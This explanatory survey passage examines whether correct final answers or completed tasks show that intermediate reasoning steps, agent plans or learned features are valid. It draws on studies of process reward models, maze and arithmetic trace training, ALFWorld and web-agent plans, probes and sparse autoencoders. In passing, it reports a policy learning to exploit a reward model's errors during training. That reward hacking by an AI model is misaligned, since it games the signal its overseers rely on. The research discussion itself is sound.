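Language models usually write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a mathematics problem, but the training described above rewards only the answer. The trace is an intermediate artifact because a model produces each word from everything before it, so the answer can depend on the steps. Whether the steps are right also matters when people read a trace to find out how a model reached its answer.

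Suppose a shop has 5 boxes of 12 pens and sells 15 pens. A model works out how many are left:

1. 5 × 12 = 50
2. 50 − 15 = 45

Both lines, 5 × 12 = 50 and 50 − 15 = 45, are wrong, since the correct results are 60 and 35. The final answer of 45 is still right because the first error makes it 10 too low and the second makes it 10 too high. An evaluator who checks only the answer would give full marks, but a shopkeeper who copied the first line into the stock records would record 10 pens too few.

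An answer can also be correct despite an error that no second error cancels, for instance when a later step multiplies the wrong number by zero. The model may also correct its mistake in a later line, such as "5 × 12 is actually 60, so 45 are left." That trace contains a wrong line, but the reasoning that supports the final answer is sound, so evaluators have to decide whether to count corrected errors.

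### How often right answers follow wrong steps

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions by 12 language models. They asked people with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics to mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The annotators didn't assess later steps, because it is unclear whether a step that follows logically from a wrong number is itself wrong. The researchers kept a solution only if three annotators agreed on it, and discarded about 30 per cent.

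Of the solutions that reached the right answer to a grade-school problem, 3.5 per cent contained a wrong step. The figure was 18.8 per cent for MATH, a set of competition problems. For two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, it was 32.2 per cent and 51.8 per cent respectively.

The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may be too high for current ones. The rise with difficulty is more likely to hold, because it appeared in every model. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each set, so their data don't show how often a wrong step leads to a right answer in ordinary use.

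### Testing a judge of steps by the answers it selects

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score. Developers use the step scores to choose between finished solutions, to guide a search through partial ones or to train a policy. They have usually tested process reward models by best-of-N selection among solutions from another model, called the generator. The evaluator multiplies each solution's step scores to get an overall score and counts how often the highest-scoring solution has the right answer, without checking whether its steps are correct.

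Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that this test is biased. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on step labels from people, from a language model acting as a judge, and from Monte Carlo estimation. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as right if any continuation reaches the right answer. This method is itself an extrinsic evaluation. After "5 × 12 = 50", a capable model may recover from the error and reach 45, and the method then labels the wrong line as right.

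They tested the results by best-of-8 selection on seven sets of problems, and also on ProcessBench. The ProcessBench score combines *a*, the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error, with *b*, the share of faultless solutions that it accepts:

2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A model that accepts everything scores 0.

| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 (%) | ProcessBench score |
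|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, public data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The model trained on people's labels was the best at finding errors, but two others beat it at best-of-8. The larger gap was only one point, and more than two-thirds of it came from one of the seven sets of problems. A stronger argument against best-of-8 is that the models' scores differed by only 1.6 points on it, compared with 27.6 on ProcessBench. All four models also did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2 per cent of the time.

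Zhang and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to generators that reach right answers through wrong steps. Suppose that one of eight solutions to the pen problem has the two cancelling errors and that none is free of errors. A process reward model that detects both errors may give a higher total score to a solution with one small slip and a wrong answer, and be penalized for selecting it. A model that misses the errors can select the solution with the right answer. The stricter model is not penalized if it can select a flawless solution instead, so the bias should matter most on hard problems, where flawless solutions are rare.

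Many process reward models miss wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. On such solutions in ProcessBench, nine models each found the error in between 3.8 and 38.2 per cent of cases, averaged over the four sets of problems. Zhang and colleagues built two new models, partly by keeping only solutions on which Monte Carlo estimation and a language-model judge agreed. These models found the error in 53.9 and 58.1 per cent of cases.

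They also suspect that tuning for best-of-N has led process reward models to score answers rather than steps. When an evaluator multiplies step scores, one very low score can rule out a solution. In four public models, the lowest score fell on the last step, which typically contains the answer, in more than 40 per cent of solutions. This fits their suspicion, but the training labels could produce the same pattern. In Monte Carlo estimation, there is nothing left to continue after the last step, so its label records whether the answer is right.

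The clearest contrast is between an outcome reward model and the new process reward model, both with 72 billion parameters. Their best-of-8 scores were almost level, at 68.9 per cent for the outcome reward model and 69.3 per cent for the process reward model. On ProcessBench, the outcome reward model scored 38.9 and the process reward model 78.3.

Scores on best-of-8 and ProcessBench are still correlated. Across the 11 process reward models in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.84, but it drops to 0.33 without their own two models, which lead on both tests.

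### How newer process reward models do on both tests

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), Jia, Fang and colleagues trained a process reward model with no step labels, only whether each final answer was right. They assumed that a solution is wrong if any of its steps is wrong. In their first attempt, they used the highest error estimate for any step as the estimate for the whole solution. The model learned to score only the last step properly and gave meaningless scores to the others. Training on final answers can therefore produce a model that evaluates the answer instead of the steps, even if nobody tunes it for best-of-N.

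They solved this with a weighted average in which every step has some influence. The new model scored highest on both tests, with 40.2 on ProcessBench and a best-of-N average of 55.2 per cent. But among the five methods they compared it with, the two worst at finding errors were the two best at selecting answers.

Their results also show that the generator affects how well best-of-N distinguishes between process reward models. With 64 solutions per problem from Mistral 7B, a weak generator, the six process reward models scored between 17.2 and 35.4 per cent. With the stronger Qwen2.5-7B, they scored between 68.4 and 71.4 per cent.

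Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, allow for errors that a later step repairs. Their model estimates two probabilities for each step. One is the probability *b* that the step breaks reasoning that was valid until then, and the other is the probability *r* that it repairs reasoning that was not. If *v* is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

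*v*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *v*)*r*

Suppose the line "5 × 12 = 50" reduces this probability from 1 to 0.1. If the next line corrects the error, with *b* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.8, the probability rises to about 0.82.

They trained versions of the model on step labels, on answer labels and on both. Besides testing these versions with best-of-N and on ProcessBench, they used the scores to train a policy and to guide a search that repeatedly extends the most promising partial solutions.

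| Training labels | Best-of-N (%) | ProcessBench score | Guided search (%) | Trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 74.2 | 56.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Steps only | 72.0 | 58.3 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Both | 74.4 | 65.8 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

Adding step labels to answer labels raised the best-of-N score by 0.2 points, the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points, and the trained policy's accuracy by 3.8 points. A developer who looked only at best-of-N would conclude that step labels add almost nothing. Judging a process reward model by an end task is less misleading if the task depends on the scores of intermediate steps, as training and search do.

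Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, defend judging process reward models by their usefulness. They trained one without labels, using the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to marks for "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. Its average ProcessBench score was about 48, well below the 73.5 of Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, but at best-of-8 the two models scored 60.1 and 60.6 per cent. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a process reward model doesn't need to locate errors perfectly to be useful.

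The best-of-8 result is weak support for this, because all ten models compared scored between 60.0 and 60.8 per cent, even though Zhang and colleagues had measured ProcessBench scores ranging from 26.6 to 73.5 for six of them. The training results are more convincing. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 82.9 per cent on MATH-500 when trained with the unlabelled model's scores, against 80.1 per cent when rewarded for correct answers. With a process reward model trained on human labels for the same solutions, training collapsed within 50 iterations because the policy learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

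For agents that use tools, *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that models with higher final accuracy generally judged steps more accurately, but some models with similar final accuracy differed markedly at this. Using judgments of both the steps and the final result to choose between attempts worked better than using only one.

### Training on another problem's reasoning

A process reward model can judge whether the steps in a trace are correct, but not whether the model that wrote them had to get them right to reach a correct answer. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested for this dependence by training models on traces taken from other problems. The models had to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The correct traces were records of A\*, a standard search algorithm that first explores the cell with the lowest total of steps taken to reach it and estimated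 distance left to the goal.

Each line of a trace records one operation of the algorithm, so a program could check a trace by carrying out its operations. The program rejected a trace if it entered a wall, jumped to a cell that wasn't adjacent, or led to a different path from the one the model gave. The models had about 380 million parameters and were trained from scratch. One group learned from correct traces, and another learned from traces that the researchers had swapped between mazes, which is placebo substitution carried out during training.

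On mazes without loops, a model trained with no traces found a valid path 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 79.9 per cent for one trained on correct traces and 83.3 per cent for one trained on swapped traces. On cave-like mazes, the model trained on swapped traces scored 89.1 per cent and the one trained on correct traces 56.2 per cent. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, so its gain can't have come from following the search steps. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness, because accuracy fell when only some of the traces were swapped and recovered as the share of swapped traces approached 100 per cent.

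In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with artificial grade-school word problems and got a very different result. A typical problem gives the number of organs in each animal and the number of animals in each habitat, then asks for the number of organs in a habitat. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23 operations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

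| Operations | Correct traces | Swapped traces | No traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 7 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 94.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 36.6 | 58.2 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 19.9 | 24.7 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

Always answering 0 would be right about 15 per cent of the time, so the model trained on swapped traces had learned almost nothing useful about the longest problems. It still averaged 82 per cent over problems with up to 15 operations, because most of those problems were short. Anyone who saw only the average might have concluded that the content of the traces hardly mattered.

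Swapped traces were far better than no traces in the mazes, but slightly worse here. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the problems get harder in different ways. The unfamiliar mazes had a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder word problems needed longer chains of calculations. A model can do only a limited amount of sequential calculation before it writes the next word, so it has to write down the intermediate results of a long chain, and a trace from another problem doesn't contain them. This explanation is plausible but untested. The maze study tested longer searches with a model trained on correct traces.

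The models in both studies are tiny by current standards. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results after further training Qwen3 8B, an existing language model, on the mazes. But large models reason in ordinary prose, which no program can check.

### What a right answer shows as problems get harder

Training on correct traces doesn't ensure that a model will write correct ones. In Puduppully and colleagues' experiment, a program checked each step against the problem for the right quantities and correct arithmetic. Among correct answers from the model trained on correct traces, 0.5 per cent had an invalid trace at 15 operations, 7.5 per cent at 20 and 31.6 per cent at 23.

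At 23 operations, about half of the 750 invalid traces behind correct answers would have looked fine to a reader who checked only their form and arithmetic. In nearly all of these, a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 traces, the mistake had no effect because the wrong quantity or the result happened to have the right value. In 119, a later step multiplied the wrong value by zero. In 20, the wrong value affected the steps leading to the answer, but the answer was still right. One of these traces calculated a number as 15 instead of 6, added 5 to it and then subtracted the same wrong number, which left the correct value of 5. Such coincidences are more common here than in ordinary arithmetic because there are only 23 possible values.

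Puduppully and colleagues say that a correct answer becomes weaker evidence of a valid trace as problems get harder. The last three columns of this table, calculated from their counts, allow a more exact statement.

| Operations | Correct answers with a valid trace (%) | All answers with a valid trace (%) | Correct when the trace is invalid (%) | Effect of a correct answer on the odds of a valid trace |
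|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.5 | 98.8 | 41 | × 2.4 |
| 20 | 92.5 | 80.2 | 32 | × 3.0 |
| 23 | 68.4 | 42.4 | 32 | × 3.0 |

The compensation rate did not rise with difficulty. A correct answer multiplied the odds of a valid trace by two or three at every level, so it was about as informative on hard problems as on easy ones. But the model wrote fewer valid traces for harder problems, so those odds started lower.

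Length alone can explain part of the decline, because one wrong step makes a whole trace invalid. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of error, about 10 per cent of ten-step traces and half of 70-step traces would contain an error. The mazes show a similar decline. The share of correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 87.9 per cent for searches within the range of lengths used in training to 51.8 per cent for the longest searches.

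Further training on end results can make valid traces less common among correct answers. When Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model trained on correct traces, the share of cave-like mazes it solved rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The share of all these mazes that it solved with a valid trace fell from about 46 to about 39 per cent. This decline isn't inevitable, since on mazes without loops almost all correct paths still had valid traces.

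An invalid trace can still help a model reach the answer. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces in which they had scrambled the words and symbols in the first 30 per cent of the sentences. This model never wrote a valid trace, but it solved 74.9 per cent of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7 per cent for the model trained without traces. The scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the rest of the trace was intact.

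A correct answer can therefore support different conclusions about whether a trace helped and whether its steps are right. On a four-operation problem, a correct answer is no evidence that the trace helped, since models without traces always solved these too. The steps are very likely to be right, though, because a model trained on correct traces rarely makes mistakes on short problems. At 20 operations, a correct answer is good evidence that the trace helped, because models without useful traces seldom succeed. But the trace is more likely to contain an error than on a short problem, so anyone who wants to reuse the steps has more reason to check them.

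## Does a completed task show that the plan was good?

Many agents write a plan before they act, or receive one from another model or a person. The plan is an intermediate artifact, and the part of the agent that chooses actions is its consumer. Household tasks show how a task can fail despite a good plan or succeed despite a bad one. Three of the four examples below come from runs in ALFWorld, a simulated home that an agent controls with typed commands. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) published these runs with the agents' plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*

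- **The agent ignores the plan.** A plan tells a robot to search every drawer for the pepper shaker. The robot sees it on the countertop and takes it. (This example is invented.)
- **The agent repairs the plan.** A plan said to take a mug from the countertop. The agent went to one countertop, then to a second, and found the mug there.
- **The agent fails to carry out a sound plan.** The task was to heat a tomato and put it in the garbage can. The plan covered both steps, but after 20 actions the agent was still busy with the tomato at the microwave.
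- **The environment forgives a mistake.** An agent typed "put" to place a pepper shaker in a drawer, as its plan said, and then "move". The simulator had apparently not accepted the first command, but the error cost only one turn. A robot that drops a glass doesn't get a second try.

### High marks for plans that failed

Oota and colleagues compared several ways of using a plan. With a predefined plan, the agent follows the original steps unchanged. With a sequential plan, it can revise the remaining steps after each one. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. In search, the agent writes up to four plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a model picks the most promising attempt. They also tested an ordinary loop, in which the agent chose one action at a time and could see its plan but depart from it.

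A language model, Gemma-4-26B, scored each initial plan from 0 to 3. It saw the goal, the available tools and the plan, but not what happened next. These are the average scores and success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks:

| Use of the plan | DeepSeek-V4: plan score | DeepSeek-V4: success (%) | Qwen3.6: plan score | Qwen3.6: success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predefined | 2.75 | 55 | 2.44 | 56 |
| Sequential | 2.84 | 64 | 2.66 | 68 |
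| Hierarchical | 2.72 | 85 | 2.82 | 74 |
| Search | 2.53 | 91 | 1.94 | 79 |
| Ordinary loop | 2.84 | 48 | 2.76 | 54 |

For both models, search had the lowest plan scores and the highest success rate. Oota and colleagues also correlated the scores with success task by task, for each row and model in two separate runs. None of the 20 correlations exceeded 0.181 in absolute value, and 11 were negative.

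### Poor plans, poor judging or compensation?

Generous marking partly explains the low correlations. If the judge used whole numbers, an average of 2.84 means that at least 84 per cent of plans got full marks, and scores that vary so little can't predict much. The two largest correlations came from Qwen's search plans, which had the lowest average score and so had more room to vary.

The judge also seems to have missed real flaws. DeepSeek completed every step of its sequential plans but succeeded on only 64 per cent of tasks, so at least a fifth of the tasks failed even though the initial plan had full marks and the agent completed its steps. Some of these failures may have come from a later revision, or from a step that the agent completed without the intended effect. The judge also had no information about where things were in the house. Looking for a tomato in the fridge is sensible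 even if the tomato is on the countertop, so a good plan can fail through bad luck.

DeepSeek's 91 per cent success rate with search comes from trying an average of 3.3 plans per task. If three independent attempts each had a 56 per cent chance of success, and the model always picked a successful one when there was one, search would also succeed 91 per cent of the time. The individual plans could therefore have been worse than the sequential ones. Repeated attempts with hierarchical plans did better than search, at 96 per cent. But search also beat three attempts without a plan by 12 to 38 percentage points, so extra attempts don't explain its whole advantage.

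The ordinary loop shows clear evidence of compensation. A program checked whether the agent's actions matched its plan's steps in order. DeepSeek kept to its plan in 27 per cent of runs but succeeded in 48 per cent, so it succeeded without following the plan in at least 21 per cent. For Qwen, the figure is at least 30 per cent. These are rough estimates, because it is often unclear whether an agent has followed a plan. Two people who judged the same 100 runs agreed on only 71 of them.

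Without any plan, DeepSeek still succeeded 44 per cent of the time. By the odds rule, a success in the ordinary loop multiplies the odds that the agent had a plan at all by only 1.09. Success is even weaker evidence that the plan was good. In the study, the judge's scores barely separated good plans from bad ones, and how an agent used its plan mattered more. DeepSeek's sequential plans and those in the ordinary loop had the same average score, but their success rates differed by 16 percentage points. The study therefore doesn't show that the plans were generally poor.

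### When people write the plan

Researchers can test execution separately by giving the agent a plan they believe is right, which is a form of oracle substitution. Aghzal, Stein and Yao did this in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) with 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and saving it as the home store. They based the plans on steps that experts had marked as essential, and checked and corrected the plans by hand.

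With these plans, GPT-5-nano completed every subgoal in 38.5 per cent of tasks and succeeded in 36.4 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 29.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3 per cent. These are small models from 2025, and stronger ones would probably do better. Many of GPT-5-nano's problems were clearly in execution. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page, and when it went directly to a web address, the page didn't exist in 32 per cent of cases.

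Anyone who judged the plans by these results would have rejected most of them, so false fails can be very common when the executor is weak. However, a plan that suits a person may not suit an agent. The human plans had three subgoals on average, while the model's own plans in plain English had five or six. When the model split a human step that the agent couldn't carry out, the agent could often carry out the smaller steps. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a mismatch between the plan and the agent, rather than poor execution alone.

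Aghzal and colleagues also let the model revise its own plan once after it had explored the website. The revised plans matched the human ones less closely. In plain-English plans, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6 to 56.1 per cent. Yet the agents completed more subgoals and tasks. So similarity to an expert's plan is also an imperfect measure of quality, because the expert didn't plan around what this agent had found or could do.

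### Changing or damaging the plan

Researchers can find out how much a bad plan matters by damaging a plan and rerunning the task. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Plan to Action*, using 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models. The standard plan for fixing a bug was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch.

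All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Two of them lost little, because they went through most of the same steps anyway. Leaving only the reproduction or validation step out of the plan generally did more harm than removing the whole plan. An incomplete plan can lead an agent to skip a step it would otherwise have taken. But DeepSeek-R1's results exaggerate the effect, since the model often failed by writing commands in the wrong format when its plan lacked the reproduction step.

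The agents sometimes overrode a bad plan. When Liu and colleagues told them to patch the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced it first anyway. The standard plan could also do harm. For each model, there were between 4 and 16 bugs that it consistently fixed only without a plan. With the plan, it wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept changing its patch to satisfy that test.

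Comparing how closely successful and failed runs followed the plan can be misleading. GPT-5 mini followed the plan slightly more closely in failed runs, although the difference could easily be chance. Even if it's real, it doesn't show that following the plan caused the failures, because the model tended to skip steps on easy bugs and follow the plan on hard ones.

An agent can also follow a plan closely without any visible effect on success. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, gave customer-service agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two useful records, A or B, to read first. On retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna read A first in 91 per cent of runs when the plan put A first, and in less than 1 per cent when it put B first. Without a plan, it read A first in 85 per cent. Removing the plan that put A first therefore changed little, but only because the model usually read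 A first anyway.

In a separate set of complete retail tasks, Luna succeeded 80.0 per cent of the time without a plan, 77.8 per cent with the A plan and 75.6 per cent with the B plan. These differences are too small to be reliable with 15 tasks. Both plans used an acceptable order, so similar success rates are expected and don't show that a wrong plan would have been harmless. The end score can also leave out extra token use. On airline tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash had almost the same success rate with and without a plan, but used about 50 per cent more tokens with one.

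In some systems, nothing makes up for a damaged plan. *Alpha* (2026) compared a language-model agent with a scripted controller on robot tasks with various faults. In the 60 matched pairs of runs where the planner's output was not corrupted, the agent and the script each succeeded 33 times. In the other 15 pairs, where it was corrupted, the published totals imply that the script succeeded every time and the agent never did. The agent's chance of succeeding with a corrupted plan was probably below 18 per cent, so a success would be good evidence that its plan was intact.

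The meaning of a failure also depends on how the plan was damaged. *AgentPerturb* (2026), a test of agents' robustness, damages plans by removing an essential step, giving a wrong detail, such as an incorrect tool name, or adding at least 300 words of irrelevant text. In the last case, the correct instructions are still there, so a failure is better evidence of the agent's ability to find them than of whether the plan was right.

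### Should a step be judged by where it leads?

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow*, argue that only the final result can show whether a step was worth taking. They study workflows in which several agents each do part of a task and each agent's output should meet certain conditions. A step that meets its conditions can still mislead later agents, and a step that violates its conditions can help them. They conclude, about a step's worth, that "no local judgment of that step, however it is computed, recovers it".

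In their example, an agent has to say which images contain certain information, and the condition is that it identify the useful ones. The agent names two images, which meets the condition, but neither contains the information, and the workflow reaches a wrong answer. After a repair, the agent correctly reports that no image contains the information, and the workflow reaches the right answer. This report breaks the condition because it names no image. Scoring the steps by this condition would therefore pass the harmful step and fail the helpful one.

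The example is a good argument against that condition, but not against all local checks. The condition tested whether the agent had named some images, not whether they contained the information. A checker who looked at the images would have rejected the first answer and accepted the second without knowing the final result.

Guo and colleagues' argument is stronger for usefulness, because a step can be true and still contribute nothing, and nobody can tell how much it contributes without considering what comes next. But one final result is also poor evidence of usefulness, because it depends on the agents that follow as well as the step itself. Measuring a step's usefulness would require rerunning the task many times from that step with the same agents.

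Their own method relies on local checks because the final result isn't available while the workflow is running. It compares each step's output with the step's conditions and repairs any step that fails. With Qwen3.5-9B, this raised accuracy from 22.2 to 23.8 per cent. The method is supposed to undo a repair if the step still breaks its conditions, so it is unclear why it kept the repair in the example.

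Rosen and Rosen argue the opposite, that intermediate products need their own checks because later work depends on them. Their telehealth example introduces a new budget rule. Suppose the system then updates the criteria, the recommendation and the memo but not the implementation plan. The memo now looks right, but anyone who starts the programme from the old plan may exceed the budget.

They propose measuring this directly. If *G* is the set of items that should change and *R* is the set that the system changed, the two scores are

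|*R* ∩ *G*| / |*R*| and |*R* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

The first score falls when the system changes things it should have left alone, and the second falls when it misses something it should have changed. Here the first score is 1 and the second is 3/4, because the system updated three of the four items. Rosen and Rosen acknowledge that a carefully stored plan can still be wrong, and that short, disposable tasks may not need any of this.

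The two positions conflict most clearly when a false step leads to a right answer. If the agent had named the wrong images and a later agent had recovered, someone judging only by the final result would have no reason to object to the step. But anyone who later used the list of images as evidence would be misled. A step or plan that people intend to keep therefore needs its own check. The mug plan worked with an agent that went on to a second countertop, but a robot that followed it literally might stop at the first.

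## Does usefulness in a task show that a learned feature is real?

Each layer of a neural network also produces an intermediate artifact, a list of numbers called activations, which later layers take as input. A learned feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to some property of the network's input, such as a word being a noun or a request being harmful. Nobody specifies these features in advance, so researchers have to look for them, and they often judge a proposed feature by how well they can do some task with it. But they can do well on the task even if the network doesn't represent the property, or represents it without using it.

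### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. If it predicts well, they may conclude that the network represents the property. But a probe is also a downstream component, so it can compensate for information the activations lack. Suppose the activations only identify each word. A powerful probe can still learn from its training data that "dog" is usually a noun and label it correctly, even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

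Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with random labels. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 parts of speech at random, so "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained probes to predict these labels. The network had no reason to represent them, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label went with which word. They called the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones its selectivity. These are their results for ELMo, an early language model:

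| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are about equally accurate on the real labels, but the large one could learn almost any labelling of words. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes it easier to tell words apart.

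Random labels are an imperfect control because even a weak probe can learn them if the activations identify each word very clearly. A high control score is therefore not always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. It had the lowest selectivity, which is the gap between the two scores, and so ranked worst in the comparison, although another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite.

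The control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a model's internal state from a reasoning trace into another run will succeed. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the trace, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, so they had detected more than position.

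*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying networks, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes a property. Even then, the network may not use the property.

### Sparse autoencoders and random dictionaries

Probes find only the properties that somebody thinks to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to find features without being told what they are. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

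*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*_m *d*_m

Each *d* is a direction, a list of numbers as long as *x*, and each *z* is the strength of one unit. The autoencoder's encoder sets the strengths, nearly all of which are zero, and its decoder holds the directions. Training makes the sum as close to *x* as possible while keeping few units active. Researchers hope that each unit will stand for one feature of the network. They often measure success by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always outputting the average *x*.

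In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial data with known features. The features were 3,200 random directions, and each example combined about 20 of them. The autoencoders' dictionaries also had 3,200 units. When some features were much more common than others, four types of autoencoder all reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent.

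Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues turned to a form of placebo substitution. They trained autoencoders with one part held at, or near, its random starting values:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions stay random, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).
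- With a frozen encoder, the patterns that activate each unit stay random, and the autoencoder learns only the thresholds for activation and the directions.

They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on several tests. The probing test picks the single unit that best separates two classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Random guessing would score 0.5. The editing test alters units to change one fact, so that the model places Paris in Japan, without changing related facts, such as the language Parisians speak. Its score is the average of the results for these two goals. The table shows one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model.

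| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also tested whether the units were easy to interpret. A language model described each unit after seeing text that activated it, then used the description to predict which other passages would activate the unit. The predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one.

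Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match fully trained autoencoders. They pick the best baseline for each test, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen one for editing, but neither comes close to the trained autoencoders on every test. In their more detailed comparisons, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 cases for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so training clearly has some benefit. The results do support their narrower conclusion that a good score on these tests doesn't establish that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

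The baselines are also less random than they seem. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn up to 37 degrees from where it began, so a unit initially unrelated to a feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. However, a stricter minimum of 0.95, or 18 degrees, lowered the editing score only to 0.68. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn which text should activate each unit, which is what the probing test depends on. The frozen encoder is therefore a fairer baseline for probing. It achieved 62 per cent of the fully trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing, probably because some of its 73,728 random units matched the categories by chance.

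The editing test also gives about half marks to an edit that changes nothing, because such an edit fails to alter the chosen fact but leaves all the others alone. On another model, Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and a probing score of 0.5, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained version. Without the failed autoencoder's score, 0.527 might have looked like a modest success.

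### Do these features beat simpler methods?

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts that a model uses, they ought to make some practical task easier. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. For each dataset, they selected the probe that did best on validation data and scored it on new data. They compared the results of choosing from five ordinary kinds of probe with the results when probes that read autoencoder units were added to the choices. With plenty of training data, an autoencoder probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average score. The added probes also didn't help consistently when examples were scarce, one class was rare, some labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

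Some earlier work had found that autoencoder probes had an advantage over ordinary ones, and Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison could produce that result. When every probe read only the activations at the last word or part of a word, autoencoder probes outperformed ordinary ones 2.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 19.6 per cent when only autoencoder probes could use the whole text, and 8.7 per cent when both kinds could.

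They also found that a unit can detect something narrower than its description suggests. One unit appeared to detect mentions of living rooms, and in English text it identified them almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99 where guessing gets 0.5. When they translated the test text into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the unit responded to the English phrase and not to the French one.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got a similar result on a task with more practical importance. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, they trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on unfamiliar ones, including some with new tricks for getting around a model's safety training. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 out of 1. Single autoencoder units did much worse. Combinations of about 20 units fitted the training data but did not carry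 over as well to the new requests. Largely because of this and similar findings elsewhere, the team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

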